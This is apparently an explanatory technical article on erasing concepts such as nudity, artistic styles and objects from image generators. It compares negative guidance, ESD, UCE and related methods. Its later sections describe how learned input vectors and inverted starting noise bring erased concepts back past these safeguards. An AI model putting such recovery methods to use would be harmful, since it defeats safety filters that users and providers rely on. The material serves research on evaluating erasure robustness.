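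The test on Stable Diffusion used only five prompts, each implying an object without naming it. One was a British breakfast, which usually comes with eggs. Each prompt had a relevant negative prompt ("Egg, sausage") and an irrelevant one ("The view of a skyline"). Koulischer and colleagues compared how much each negative prompt changed the picture. For all five prompts, dynamic guidance separated the two cases better than constant guidance, and it left most pictures almost unchanged when the negative prompt was irrelevant. But they chose the settings separately for each prompt and did not use a detector to check whether the eggs were gone.

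### Why combined predictions miss their target

Most of these methods wouldn't sample from their target distribution even with perfect noise predictions. A diffusion sampler reverses the process of adding noise, so at every noise level it needs the score of the target distribution with that much noise added. Guidance instead adds noise to each distribution separately and then combines their scores.

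*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, by Du and colleagues, shows the mismatch for a product q₁(x)q₂(x), the "and" of two concepts. The sampler needs the score of the product after noise has blurred it. Summing the two concepts' scores instead gives the score of the product of the two blurred distributions, which is a different distribution. At full noise, for example, each blurred distribution is a bell curve with variance 1, and so is the blurred product. The product of the two blurred distributions has variance ½, so the summed score pulls samples towards the centre twice as hard as it should from the first step.

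Ratios have the same problem, but it is less obvious because the correct distribution and the one described by the combined score agree at full noise. Suppose ordinary pictures follow a bell curve around 0 with variance 1, and the unwanted ones follow a narrower curve around 1 with variance ½. Ratio negation with η = 0.5 then gives a bell curve around −2. Halfway through sampling, with α² = σ² = ½, the noisy samples should centre on −1.41, but the combined score describes a distribution centred on −0.57. The two distributions come together again as the noise disappears, but the samples have followed the wrong one for most of the run and may not have time to correct.

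The complement avoids this problem at strength one. Given a large collection of pictures, some of them of dogs, you could remove the dogs and then add noise to the rest, or add noise to everything and then remove the noisy pictures that began as dogs. Both give the same collection, because noise acts on each picture separately. The original distribution is a mixture of dogs and everything else, and adding noise to a mixture is the same as mixing the noisy parts. So the noisy version of p(x|not n) is proportional to p(z)[1 − p(n|z)] at every noise level, which is exactly the distribution that dynamic guidance uses.

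This doesn't work at other strengths. Suppose a noisy picture is equally likely to have come from a dog or from something else, and every finished picture is clearly one or the other. Squaring the weight 1 − p doesn't change the weights of the finished pictures, since they are all 0 or 1. The correct weight for the noisy picture is therefore still ½, but the squared formula gives ¼. Takagi and Sugiyama point out this error in the work of Koulischer and colleagues, who assume that the formula holds at any strength. The image tests above used strengths far above one.

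At strength one, the remaining difficulty is p, because its step-to-step update is exact only with infinitely many steps. Takagi and Sugiyama measured the effect on their artificial problem with twelve clusters, giving dynamic guidance the exact scores. With 100 steps, its samples had an average probability of 0.053 of belonging to an unwanted cluster, compared with 0.012 for a sampler that used the true score of the target. With 2,000 steps, the figures were 0.020 and 0.011, which closed most of the gap.

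### Repairing the sampler

The combined score is the correct score of the product or ratio of the blurred distributions, even though it is wrong for reversing the noise. Du and colleagues therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to sample from that product or ratio at each noise level. MCMC takes many small steps along the score, adding a little fresh noise each time, until the samples settle. The sampler then lowers the noise level and repeats. At zero noise the distributions are no longer blurred, so the combined distribution is the intended one.

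Du and colleagues tested this on scenes with several objects, combining one model with itself to place each object at a specified position. With five objects, standard sampling got every position right in 57.4% of scenes, and the best MCMC method for an ordinary diffusion model raised this to 62.3%. Adding more standard sampling steps is not a substitute, since standard sampling still fitted the target much worse in a two-dimensional test that gave both methods the same amount of computation. None of these tests involved "not", but the same mathematics applies to a ratio that has a finite total. The main drawback is that the more sophisticated MCMC methods can take five times as long as standard sampling.

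Another repair runs many samples side by side and gives each one a weight. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, work out how the combined distribution should change from one noise level to the next and how guidance actually moves the samples. The weights correct for the mismatch between the two. From time to time, the sampler copies samples with large weights and discards those with small ones. For guidance, the weights depend only on the difference between two scores that the sampler has already computed, so they take almost no extra computation.

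Their formula covers p(z)^(1−β) · p(z|c)^β, where β is the guidance scale. Setting β = −η gives ratio negation. The logarithm of each weight then grows in proportion to η(η + 1) times the squared length of the concept direction. In the earlier example on a line, that length is close to zero at −2 and large at 2 and beyond, so the correction gives more weight to samples that are already far from the concept. This weighting is correct for the ratio, but any such repair is limited because a more accurate sampler also reproduces the ratio's distortions more faithfully.

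Skreta and colleagues tested the correction on ordinary guidance, using Stable Diffusion XL and eight prompts that each asked for two objects in two different colours. On a benchmark that checks objects and colours, standard guidance scored 0.16 and the corrected version scored 0.27. However, a few samples soon had nearly all the weight, so the batch ended up as near-copies of one picture. They had to run 64 samples to get one image. Dividing the weights by a constant and resampling only during part of the run restored the variety, and the score was 0.28, but these changes made the method inexact.

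*Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Mattar and Freedman, 2026) extends the approach to almost any formula that combines several models' probabilities, such as a softened ratio, p₁/(1 + Cp₂), where C is a constant. The denominator is never less than 1, so this ratio always has a finite total, unlike the plain ratio. On two overlapping bell curves, with 100,000 samples per model, the results closely matched the exact answer. Mattar and Freedman then trained one model on the digits 1 and 6 and another on 1 and 7, and used the softened ratio to favour 6, the digit that only the first model had seen. They judged these images by eye because they had no exact answer to compare them with. The method also has to track each model's probability for every sample, which required estimates and clipping even for pictures of 28 by 28 pixels.

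### Learning the probability from the samples

Takagi and Sugiyama's particle method, published in October 2026, combines weights with a better estimate of p. Its target is the complement with the weight 1 − p raised to a power λ. A batch of samples moves through the noise levels together, and each step has three parts:

1. An existing method of negative guidance moves every sample.
2. A small classifier learns to estimate p from examples of the unwanted concept and from the batch itself.
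3. Samples that the classifier considers unlikely to show the concept gain weight, and when the weights become too uneven, the sampler copies the heavy samples and drops the light ones.

Training the classifier is the hard part, because the batch isn't sorted into pictures with and without the concept. Takagi and Sugiyama use positive-unlabelled learning, which needs only examples of the concept and an unsorted mixture. If a quarter of all pictures show the concept, you can calculate the average of any quantity over the pictures without it by taking the average over the whole mixture, subtracting a quarter of the average over the examples, and dividing by three quarters. The classifier's training loss is such an average, so it can learn as if it had seen labelled pictures of both kinds. But guidance has already moved the batch away from the model's ordinary mixture, so a second set of weights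 corrects for this shift. The method also requires a rough estimate of the share of pictures that show the concept.

The weighted samples provably converge to the target as the number of samples and examples grows. The result holds for any λ and a finite number of steps. It doesn't require perfect noise predictions, because the target is defined by what the model's own sampler produces, but it does require a classifier flexible enough to represent the true p. On the twelve clusters, the method's samples had an average probability of 0.012 of belonging to an unwanted cluster, matching the sampler that uses the true score. Their distance from the target distribution was 1.8, compared with 1.5 for that sampler and 20.5 for ratio negation with η = 1.

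The proof doesn't cover the image experiments. With only 128 samples and thousands of dimensions, the full weights would have varied too much, so Takagi and Sugiyama left out the factor that corrects for the guidance in step 1. On CIFAR-10, they also used a simpler training loss that treats the batch as if it contained no unwanted pictures.

The results on CIFAR-10 were modest. The guidance step used the Safe Denoiser, a method that pushes samples away from example pictures. Used alone, it left aeroplanes in 4.8% of pictures, and the particle method with λ = 1 reduced this to 3.3%. When the goal was to avoid all four kinds of vehicle, the share of pictures showing one fell from 27.6% to 19.9%. Raising λ to 2 gave no further improvement on average, and the share varied widely between batches.

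The method did better on the café scenes. The table gives the average probability that a style detector assigned to Van Gogh, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of two sets of images differ. The comparison set is the earlier filtered set, the quarter of images least like a Van Gogh. The last row gives the results of applying the same filter to a fresh set.

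| Method | Van Gogh probability | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.409 | 61.0 |
| Negative prompt, best FID | 0.224 | 82.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest published setting | 0.334 | 43.1 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, best FID | 0.303 | 44.9 |
| Particle method, 128 samples | 0.235 | 28.1 |
| Filtering | 0.238 | 18.5 |

The negative prompt suppressed the style most, but its pictures were further from the comparison set than unsteered pictures were. The particle method suppressed the style about as well as filtering did and came closest to the comparison set of all the steering methods. Its figures were worse with 64 samples instead of 128 (0.276 and 33.5), so more computation seems to help, as the theory predicts. Filtering gave a better FID but discarded three of every four pictures. The test covers only one style and one scene, and the same detector both measured the style and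 chose the comparison set.

### The weights stay as they were

Even if the particle method were exact, with unlimited samples and a perfect classifier, its images would follow the complement distribution but the model's weights would be unchanged. The model could still produce the concept. When Takagi and Sugiyama added "in the style of Van Gogh" to the prompt and used the ordinary sampler, the detector's average score rose to 0.645. Their own method relied on the model's ability to produce the style, since the classifier's examples of it came from the model's predictions for the longer prompt.

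Users who can't replace the sampler can sometimes get past a negative prompt with specially optimised inputs. Anyone who has the weights can leave the guidance out or reverse it. Takagi and Sugiyama acknowledge that their method could amplify an unwanted concept instead of suppressing it, but add that this gives people nothing they couldn't already get from the underlying model.

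## What changes when the negation is trained into the weights?

ESD, the method that erased churches in the first experiment, trains the network to output the negatively guided prediction directly. The sampler then runs as usual, with no extra term for a user to delete. Gandikota and colleagues therefore considered the weights safe to distribute, a claim that Pham and colleagues later tested.

### How ESD trains a model

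ESD uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen and the other learns. To erase churches, each training step goes as follows:

1. The learning copy starts from noise and partly generates a picture from the prompt "church". This gives a noisy picture z.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in z twice, once with the prompt "church" and once with no prompt.
3. The two predictions combine into a negatively guided target, ε(z) − η[ε(z, c) − ε(z)].
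4. The learning copy predicts the noise in z with the prompt "church", and the optimiser adjusts its weights to bring this prediction closer to the target.

If ε′ stands for the learning copy's predictions, the loss is the average of

‖ε′(z, c) − (ε(z) − η[ε(z, c) − ε(z)])‖²

The target is the noise prediction for ratio negation with exponent η. This loss is an anti-generation objective, meaning that it rewards a model for not producing a concept. It needs no pictures or captions, because the direction to avoid comes from what the frozen copy has already learned about churches.

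Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with one noisy picture per step. Each step is fairly slow because the sampler has to run part of the way to produce z. In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) used ESD to erase nudity from FLUX, a newer image generator, and training took 32 minutes.

### Which layers learn the push

Gandikota and colleagues trained two versions of ESD. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which link the prompt to the picture, and ESD-u changes only the other layers.

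When used to erase Van Gogh's style, ESD-x mostly affected prompts that named him, while ESD-u also removed parts of his style from images in other artists' styles. This broader effect is a drawback when erasing an artist's style, but it helps when erasing nudity, which often appears without being requested. On the "sexual" category of the test prompts, a pair of detectors flagged 35% of the original model's images. ESD-u with η = 1 reduced this to 16%, while ESD-x reduced it only to 23%, even with η = 3.

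### On the trained prompt, training and steering coincide

Let d be the original concept direction, ε(z, c) − ε(z). If training succeeds perfectly, the new model's prediction for "church" is ε(z) − ηd. Suppose also that its unconditional prediction hasn't changed, so ε′(z) = ε(z). Ordinary guidance on the new model then gives

ε′(z) + γ[ε′(z, c) − ε′(z)] = ε(z) + γ[−ηd] = ε(z) − γηd

This is negative guidance on the original model with strength γη. At the common guidance scale of γ = 7.5, a model trained with η = 1 moves away from churches with a strength of 7.5. A negative prompt's strength is γ − 1, so someone with the original model could get the same pictures from the same starting noise by leaving the prompt empty, typing "church" as the negative prompt and setting γ to 8.5.

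The erased model therefore has the same distortions as ratio negation, but with a higher exponent than the one used in training. In the earlier example with dogs, cats and landscapes, an exponent of 7.5 would leave about one cat in nine trillion pictures. Hong, Lee and Woo (2023) observed in *All but One* that ESD tends to turn an erased concept into something completely unrelated, as one would expect from a distribution that favours images that look least like the concept.

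Raising η to 3 or 10 raises the strength on the trained prompt to 22.5 or 75. Gandikota and colleagues tried all three values with ESD-u and found that the higher ones suppressed nudity slightly more but did much more damage to pictures of ordinary objects. Nudity fell by 83%, 88% and 92%, while a classifier's accuracy on those pictures fell by 7%, 14% and 34%.

A user study by the same researchers seems to contradict the equivalence, but it compared two different formulas, so it doesn't show that training is stronger than steering with the same formula. Thirteen participants saw five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another image was by the same person. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21. A negative prompt with the artist's name lowered this to 2.22, and ESD-x lowered it to 1.12. The steered model still had the artist's name in its main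 prompt, so the two predictions largely cancelled, as they do when "church" is in both boxes. ESD-x instead replaced the pull towards the artist with a push away.

The algebra also has an awkward consequence. Suppose someone types "church" as the negative prompt on the perfectly trained model, with an empty main prompt and γ = 8.5. The sampler now moves away from a prediction that itself points away from churches:

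ε′(z) − 7.5[ε′(z, c) − ε′(z)] = ε(z) + 7.5ηd

With η = 1, this is ordinary guidance towards churches on the original model. A model that fit ESD's target perfectly would therefore still contain the concept, because its weights would preserve the concept direction with the sign reversed. Real training only approximates the target, so the trick may not work on a real ESD model, but any failure would be due to the imperfect fit.

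The assumption about the unconditional prediction also matters. Hong and colleagues point out that the conditional and unconditional predictions share weights, so changing one can change the other. ESD's loss does nothing to prevent this. If the unconditional prediction drifts by δ, the guided prediction becomes

ε(z) − γηd − (γ − 1)δ

At γ = 7.5, guidance multiplies the drift in the unconditional prediction by 6.5. In the extreme case where the unconditional prediction moves just as far from churches as the conditional one, δ = −ηd and the strength falls from 7.5η to η. The model then steers away from churches even in pictures it makes without a prompt, but guidance no longer amplifies the effect. Hong and colleagues add a penalty on the squared difference between the old and new unconditional predictions, which keeps the unconditional prediction roughly fixed, as assumed.

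### The gap between the stated target and the loss

Gandikota and colleagues derive their loss from a changed distribution over all the model's images, p(x)/p(c|x)^η, where c is the concept to be erased. But the loss applies the prediction derived from this distribution only when the prompt is the concept's name. If the model learned the changed distribution itself for the concept "church", churches would become rare whatever the prompt.

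Changing the distribution for every prompt would take a different target. For any prompt y, the model would have to predict

ε(z, y) − η[ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

which keeps the guidance from y and subtracts the concept direction. ESD trains only on y = c, and there it replaces ε(z, y) with the unconditional prediction. A model could reach zero loss and still draw churches as often as before when the prompt is "cathedral", "a village wedding" or nothing at all.

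The loss leaves three things unconstrained:

- Predictions for other prompts, including synonyms, descriptions and input vectors that match no word.
- Predictions for noisy pictures that training did not visit. The learning copy makes its own training pictures, so it visits fewer half-formed churches as it gets better at avoiding them. Someone who adds noise to a photograph of a church and lets the model finish it may start from a picture unlike any in training.
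- The network's internal features, because the loss compares only outputs. The layers could still represent a church in full as long as the final prediction points elsewhere.

Training on one prompt also affects others, because all prompts share the same weights. Gandikota and colleagues trained five ESD-x models, each on a different description of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady". When they then asked for the tower by name, it appeared in 79 of the original model's 100 images and in an average of 38 from the retrained models, about half as many.

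ESD-u partly closes the gap because it changes layers that process every prompt, which explains its better results on prompts that never mention nudity. But the loss doesn't prevent the change from spreading to unrelated concepts or ensure that it covers the whole target concept. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and checked whether a classifier recognised what each model drew. Erasing French horns reduced their recognition rate from 99.6% to 0.4%, but the rate for the nine other objects also fell, from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing parachutes still left them recognisable in 23.8% of images, some of which had lost only the ribs of the canopy.

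### Mapping the concept to a substitute

One can teach a model what to draw in place of a concept, rather than what to avoid. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) trained a model to respond to the prompt "Grumpy Cat", the name of a famous internet cat, as it would to "cat". They generated 1,000 pictures of ordinary cats, added noise, and penalised the difference between the model's predictions for the two prompts. They held the prediction for "cat" fixed in each step, so that the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" moved towards it and not the reverse. Training took about five minutes.

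If a is the substitute, a perfect fit makes the guided prediction

ε(z) + γ[ε(z, a) − ε(z)]

The target is what the original model would predict if someone replaced "Grumpy Cat" with "cat" in the prompt. The model can already sample from this distribution, so the target avoids the distortions of the ratio. Reversing the guidance doesn't recover the concept either, since the new prediction contains the direction for the substitute and not the one for Grumpy Cat. However, a find-and-replace on the user's prompt would produce the same pictures without removing anything from the model.

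The method works well on the prompts it targets. For eight prompts that made Stable Diffusion reproduce particular training images, close copies fell from an average of 60.1% of the outputs to 0.3%. But Kumari and colleagues show that a model with Van Gogh's style ablated could still generate *The Starry Night* when the prompt was "starry night painting". They could fix this by also training on the title, but someone has to discover each such prompt first. When they trained only the text embedding, even a small misspelling of the concept's name could bring the concept back. Training the cross-attention layers made the method more resistant to this.

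Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, make a similar replacement without any gradual training. Their method, UCE, edits the matrices that turn each word's vector into a key and a value for cross-attention. Let W₀ be one of these matrices and W its replacement. UCE minimises

Σ‖Wc − W₀a‖² + Σ‖Wk − W₀k‖²

The first sum runs over the unwanted concepts c, each with a substitute a, and the second over the concepts k to keep. The edited model should handle the artist's name "Kelly McKernan" roughly as the original handled "art", while other artists' names keep their old keys and values. An exact formula gives the best W, so the edit takes less than a minute.

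UCE did better than ESD-u on the same ten kinds of object:

| | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| ESD-u | 12.6% | 63.2% |
| UCE | 2.6% | 79.8% |

UCE suppressed the objects more fully than ESD-u, even though it didn't change the layers that ESD-u trains, which help draw the objects. A network with a recognition rate of 2.6% could therefore have lost little more than the link from a name to a picture. UCE's advantage disappears when the concept doesn't depend on a name. On prompts that rarely mention nudity directly, UCE reduced nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u.

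The choice of substitute affects both how well the unwanted concept is erased and how much other concepts are damaged. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, erased one object from each of five groups of related objects, trying seven substitutes for each. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but was the worst at suppressing the unwanted one, because "waste collection vehicle" still produces a garbage truck. Among the substitutes that worked, a closely related object, such as a moving van for a garbage truck, did the least damage. An unrelated object did about as much damage as an empty prompt.

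In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) found a similar trade-off when they varied only the substitute for ten concepts. Substitutes that overlapped with the unwanted concept left more of it behind, while distant ones suppressed it more strongly but did the most damage to nearby concepts. Both groups found that the damage was concentrated on concepts close to the erased one. If the edit had simply removed one entry from a list of concepts, we would not expect it to damage similar entries.

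### Models that draw one token at a time

Some image generators don't remove noise at all. An autoregressive image model represents a picture as a long sequence of tokens, each standing for a small piece of the image, and predicts them one by one from the prompt and the tokens so far. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, transferred ESD's target to such models. They replace noise predictions with logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token:

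target logits = ℓ(no prompt) − η[ℓ(concept) − ℓ(no prompt)]

Logits are log-probabilities up to a constant, so this is ratio negation applied one token at a time, dividing each token's probability by a power of how strongly the token suggests the concept. The results always have a finite total because the vocabulary is finite, but normalising them at every token does not give exactly the ratio distribution over whole pictures.

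A direct translation of ESD damaged the model before it erased anything. The predictions with and without the prompt came from two separately generated pictures, so their difference reflected much more than the concept. Shakibania and colleagues made three changes:

- The frozen model generates one picture from the concept's prompt, and both predictions use the tokens of that picture.
- Each training step covers every token in the picture instead of a single position.
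- The learning copy matches the full target distribution instead of one chosen token, since many different tokens can depict nearly the same thing.

On an autoregressive model called Liquid, Obliviate reduced nudity from 45.8% to 3.7% of the images for one set of risky prompts, while a negative prompt reduced it to 17.7%. For the Coca-Cola logo, Obliviate reduced the rate from 94.6% to 5.2%, and a negative prompt reduced it to 73.6%. As in the user study, guidance towards the user's prompt opposed the effect of the negative prompt. On Janus-Pro, another model, the two methods performed almost equally, leaving nudity in 18.1% and 18.5% of images.

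Increasing η lowers image quality here too. The table shows results for nudity on a third model, Emu3-Gen. A lower FID means better images.

| | Nudity detected | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% | 12.1 |
| Obliviate, η = 1 | 5.0% | 15.3 |
| Obliviate, η = 1.5 | 3.2% | 20.6 |
| Obliviate, η = 2 | 2.6% | 25.6 |

Most of the suppression comes with η = 1. Doubling η to 2 removes about half of the remaining nudity but raises the FID by more than three times as much as setting η to 1 did.

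The wording of the training prompt mattered even more than the strength. Training Emu3-Gen on "Coca-Cola logo" left the brand in 4.1% of the test images. Training it on a longer description of the logo's white lettering and red background left the brand in 91.2%, although the description included the name. For nudity, the longer description worked better, with an average rate of 4.8% instead of 27.8%. These results suggest that the prompt determines which part of the model's behaviour changes, rather than just identifying a concept for the training to remove.

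Erasing several concepts together was also difficult. Shakibania and colleagues combined separately trained edits for ImageNet classes on Janus-Pro. When they erased one or two classes, those classes never appeared in the test images, but when they erased five, an erased class still appeared in 47.6% of images on average.

### Flow-matching models

Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching. Such a model mixes a picture x with noise ε along a straight line, z = tx + (1 − t)ε, and learns to predict the velocity x − ε, which points from the noise to the picture (*FlowErase-RL*, 2026).

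*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calls ESD incompatible with these models because they don't predict noise. But the obstacle is only one of notation. Rearranging the mixture gives

velocity = (z − ε)/t

so at a known z and t, a velocity prediction determines a noise prediction and vice versa. Replacing each noise prediction in ESD's target with a velocity gives the same target in different units, though the loss then weights the noise levels differently. Grebe and colleagues train ESD on FLUX in this form. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), EraseAnything, a method designed for flow-matching models, also uses a velocity version of ESD's loss and adds a penalty on attention to the concept's words.

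UCE transfers less consistently between models. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. Grebe and colleagues adapted it to FLUX but left it out of their test on Stable Diffusion 3, where the adaptation wasn't straightforward.

Their own method, GEM, combines a substitute with a push away from the concept. For a noisy picture made from the unwanted prompt, it measures the distance from the learning copy's prediction to each of the frozen copy's predictions, first for a safe prompt and then for the unwanted one. The loss is the first distance minus η times the second, or zero if that is negative. With η = 1, the value used for nudity, the loss reaches zero as soon as the prediction is closer to the safe one than to the unwanted one, so training can stop when it is only slightly closer.

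Grebe and colleagues compared the methods on FLUX and included EraseFlow, which trains on complete generation paths from a safe prompt. They erased nudity and Albert Einstein in separate edits. The last column shows how often a classifier still recognised three other public figures after the Einstein edit.

| Method | Nudity, plain prompts | Nudity, risky prompts | Einstein | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
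| Original FLUX | 77% | 51.6% | 100% | 100% |
| ESD | 56% | 46.9% | 1% | 54.7% |
| UCE | 73% | 49.3% | 0% | 77.3% |
| EraseFlow | 42% | 36.7% | 2% | 58.0% |
| GEM | 10% | 19.6% | 1% | 83.0% |

All four methods made Einstein almost disappear, but only GEM greatly reduced nudity on the plain prompts. A model produces a particular person's face in response to a name, so changing that response is enough to suppress the face. Nudity can follow from many words, and the other three methods didn't change the model's response to most of them. We can't tell from GEM's stronger suppression whether the concept is still in the weights, and Grebe and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to bring it back.

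The guidance scale may also matter on these models. *FlowErase-RL* tested ESD on FLUX.1 Schnell, a version of FLUX built for few-step sampling, with a guidance scale of 1. By the equivalence above, the strength on the trained prompt is then only η instead of the usual 7.5η. ESD left the erased objects in 54.8% of images and reduced the success rate for other objects to 55.4%, so it hardly distinguished between them. The low strength may be part of the reason, but the test comes from a paper that proposes a competing method. Instead of using a negatively guided target, that method generates complete images and rewards the model when they match a version of the prompt without the concept. It reduced the erased objects to 0.8% and kept the others at 98.1%.

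## Can the right input bring an erased concept back?

Most of the tests above used prompts that people wrote, but a generator also accepts inputs that nobody could type. Pham and colleagues used such inputs to test both steering and training. They applied seven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to keep it from drawing ten kinds of object, then left the weights unchanged. For each object, they optimised a single input vector, in effect a made-up word, until the erased model could use it to denoise 30 example pictures. They then replaced the object's name with this word, generated 500 images and ran a classifier on them. For example, churches returned in 87.4% of ESD's images. The table gives the averages over all ten objects.

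| Method | Changes the weights? | Recognised, object's name | Recognised, learned input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 77.9% | – |
| ESD | Yes | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | Yes | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | Yes | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Yes | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | Yes | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative prompt | No | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | No | 23.0% | 79.5% |

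Ablating Concepts, by Kumari and colleagues, maps a concept to a substitute. Forget-Me-Not lowers the attention weights on the concept's words, and Selective Amnesia trains the model to draw something else, in this case kangaroos.

Training suppressed the objects far better than steering did. When the prompt named the object, it appeared in about a quarter of the steered images but in only one in 500 images from ESD. However, the learned inputs still made the trained models, ESD and UCE, produce the objects at about three quarters of the original model's rate.

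The concept also came back less fully in the trained models than in the steered ones, but that gap is weak evidence that training removed part of it, because a system can resist this attack with all its weights intact. Steering leaves the original weights in place, so the concept is certainly still there, yet an ordinary learned input failed against both forms of steering. To bring the concept back, Pham and colleagues had to optimise inputs that also cancelled the push away from it. They found Safe Latent Diffusion the hardest of the seven methods to get around, especially at its strongest setting, which can change the whole content of a picture.

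Recovery varied a lot between objects. The original model drew recognisable parachutes and golf balls equally often, in 96.2% of images. After erasure with ESD, learned inputs brought parachutes back to 94.2% but golf balls only to 28.6%. Churches erased with Forget-Me-Not stayed at 0%. Pham and colleagues note that models where recovery fails can draw badly even for prompts unrelated to the erased concept, so some of these failures may reflect general damage to the model.

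Learned inputs also brought back erased artistic styles. In a user study similar to the one by Gandikota and colleagues, fifty participants rated images from models with the styles erased. The average rating was 1.31 out of 5 when the prompt named the artist and 3.7 when it used a learned input.

### Does the input supply the concept?

A learned input is optimised using pictures of the concept. Perhaps the erased model no longer contains churches, and the input brings them in from those pictures.

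In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a learned input is one vector of 768 numbers, and the same vector has to produce churches from 500 different starting noises, so it can't be storing finished pictures. Learned inputs also worked in prompts that placed the concept in new scenes, about as well on the erased models as on the original. But an input could still act as a description. A model that had never seen a church might still be able to draw stone walls, towers and pointed windows, and the right vector might make it combine them.

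If learned inputs could produce any concept, even a model trained on carefully filtered data would fail the test. Pham and colleagues recognised this problem and addressed it with two controls, the digit model trained without zeros and the film characters that were rare in the training data.

The digit experiment has the right design, because it includes a reference model that was never trained on the missing digit. But a model trained on only nine digits has few parts to combine, while Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast range of pictures. In the film-character test, which used Stable Diffusion, learned inputs worked much worse for the two rare characters, Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099, than for Sonic and Miles Morales. This makes it unlikely that an input can supply a whole concept to a model that was never trained on it. However, the test covers only four characters, who may differ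 in how hard they are to draw.

The two controls also don't measure how often learned inputs would produce the ten objects from a Stable Diffusion model that had never seen them, so there is no baseline for ESD's 60.1%. ESD would be far from removal if that rate were 10%, but close to it if the rate were 55%. The controls suggest that the rate is low.

After erasure with ESD, French horns came back in 81.6% of images and golf balls in only 28.6%, even though a white ball with dimples should be easier to describe through other features than a French horn. Recovery therefore seems to depend on what the edited model can still generate as well as on what an input can describe.

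Pham and colleagues also found that inputs learned on an erased model produced Van Gogh's style in the original model. They took this as evidence that erasure only moves a concept to a different input. This finding is weaker evidence than the controls, since an input that described the style through other features would also work on both models. It does show that the name is only one of many inputs that can produce the style. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) supports this, reporting that 50 learned inputs for Van Gogh had, on average, almost no similarity to the vector for his name.

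*PROBE* (2026), which applies the same kind of test to video generators, warns that a learned input may also capture features that usually accompany a concept instead of the concept itself. A classifier could then count a steeple and a churchyard as a recovered church.

### Starting noise and its likelihood

The random noise that sampling starts from is also an input. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, each starting noise leads to exactly one picture, and researchers can run the process backwards to find the noise for a given picture. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues did this in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) for nine erasure methods and six concepts, including churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style. All the edited models could closely reproduce pictures of the erased concepts. After ESD had erased churches, a classifier recognised a church in 96% of the reproductions, the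 same share as for the unedited model.

Finding a starting noise that brings an erased concept back is, by itself, little evidence that the model still has the concept. The starting noise for Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture it turns into, so it can encode an entire picture. Even a model trained without churches could probably reproduce a photograph of one from a specially chosen noise. The more useful question is whether random sampling would ever produce such a noise.

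This is why Rusanovsky and colleagues measured likelihood. They reasoned that a model with the concept of a church erased should need very unusual noise to draw one. Their score takes the distance between the noise for pictures of the erased concept and ordinary random noise, and compares it with the same distance for unrelated photographs. A score near 1 means the two sets of noise are about equally unusual, and a high score would suggest successful erasure.

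| Concept | After ESD | Unedited model |
|---|---|---|
| Church | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Garbage truck | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| Parachute | 2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench (a fish) | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Van Gogh | 1.77 | 1.76 |

By this measure, ESD barely changed how unusual the noise had to be. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the concepts persist. But the results would look the same if the score hardly depended on whether a model had learned the concept, and they did not test a model that had never been trained on it.

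There is a reason to suspect that the score is insensitive. For noise z with k numbers, the negative log-likelihood is

−log p(z) = (k/2) log 2π + ‖z‖²/2

The likelihood of z depends only on its length, ‖z‖. Nearly all random noise with 16,384 numbers has a length close to 128. If every number in z were 1, its length would also be 128 and its likelihood would be ordinary, even though no random draw would look like that. Likelihood can therefore rule out noise that is too long or too short, but it can't distinguish random noise from noise of the right length that encodes a church.

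The likelihood of the noise is also different from the probability of the picture. For a compressed picture x and its starting noise z, the two are related by

log p(x) = log p(z) + log|det(∂z/∂x)|

The last term measures how much of the noise space leads to pictures close to x. Erasure could shrink that region and make pictures of churches rare, even if the noise that produces any particular church picture still had its usual length. Rusanovsky and colleagues measured only the first term on the right.

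Their method can still detect a picture unlike anything the model has learned. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and searched for a noise from which the model would reproduce the result. Random noise has an average negative log-likelihood of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The noise for the intact church scored 23,050, about two standard deviations below average, while the noise for the shuffled one scored 23,890, about seven above. The model also reproduced the shuffled picture much less accurately. For a model that has learned houses and towers, a church is much less unfamiliar than a shuffled picture, so we can't infer from this test how a model without churches would score.

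Rusanovsky and colleagues also found at least ten very different starting noises that produce each of several pictures, and suggest that complete erasure may be intractable because so many noises lead to the same image. But this also shows how easily starting noise can encode a chosen picture, and the unedited model behaved much the same way.

### A network that had learned nothing

Reconstructing a picture can be misleading evidence that a model still knows an erased concept. In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for starting noise while leaving the prompt empty, so that words had no influence on the result. They called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the model's visual knowledge had survived. A few months later, in *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported that a similar search could produce recognisable pictures of Taylor Swift from a network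 with random weights. That network had learned nothing, so the information must have come from the starting noise.

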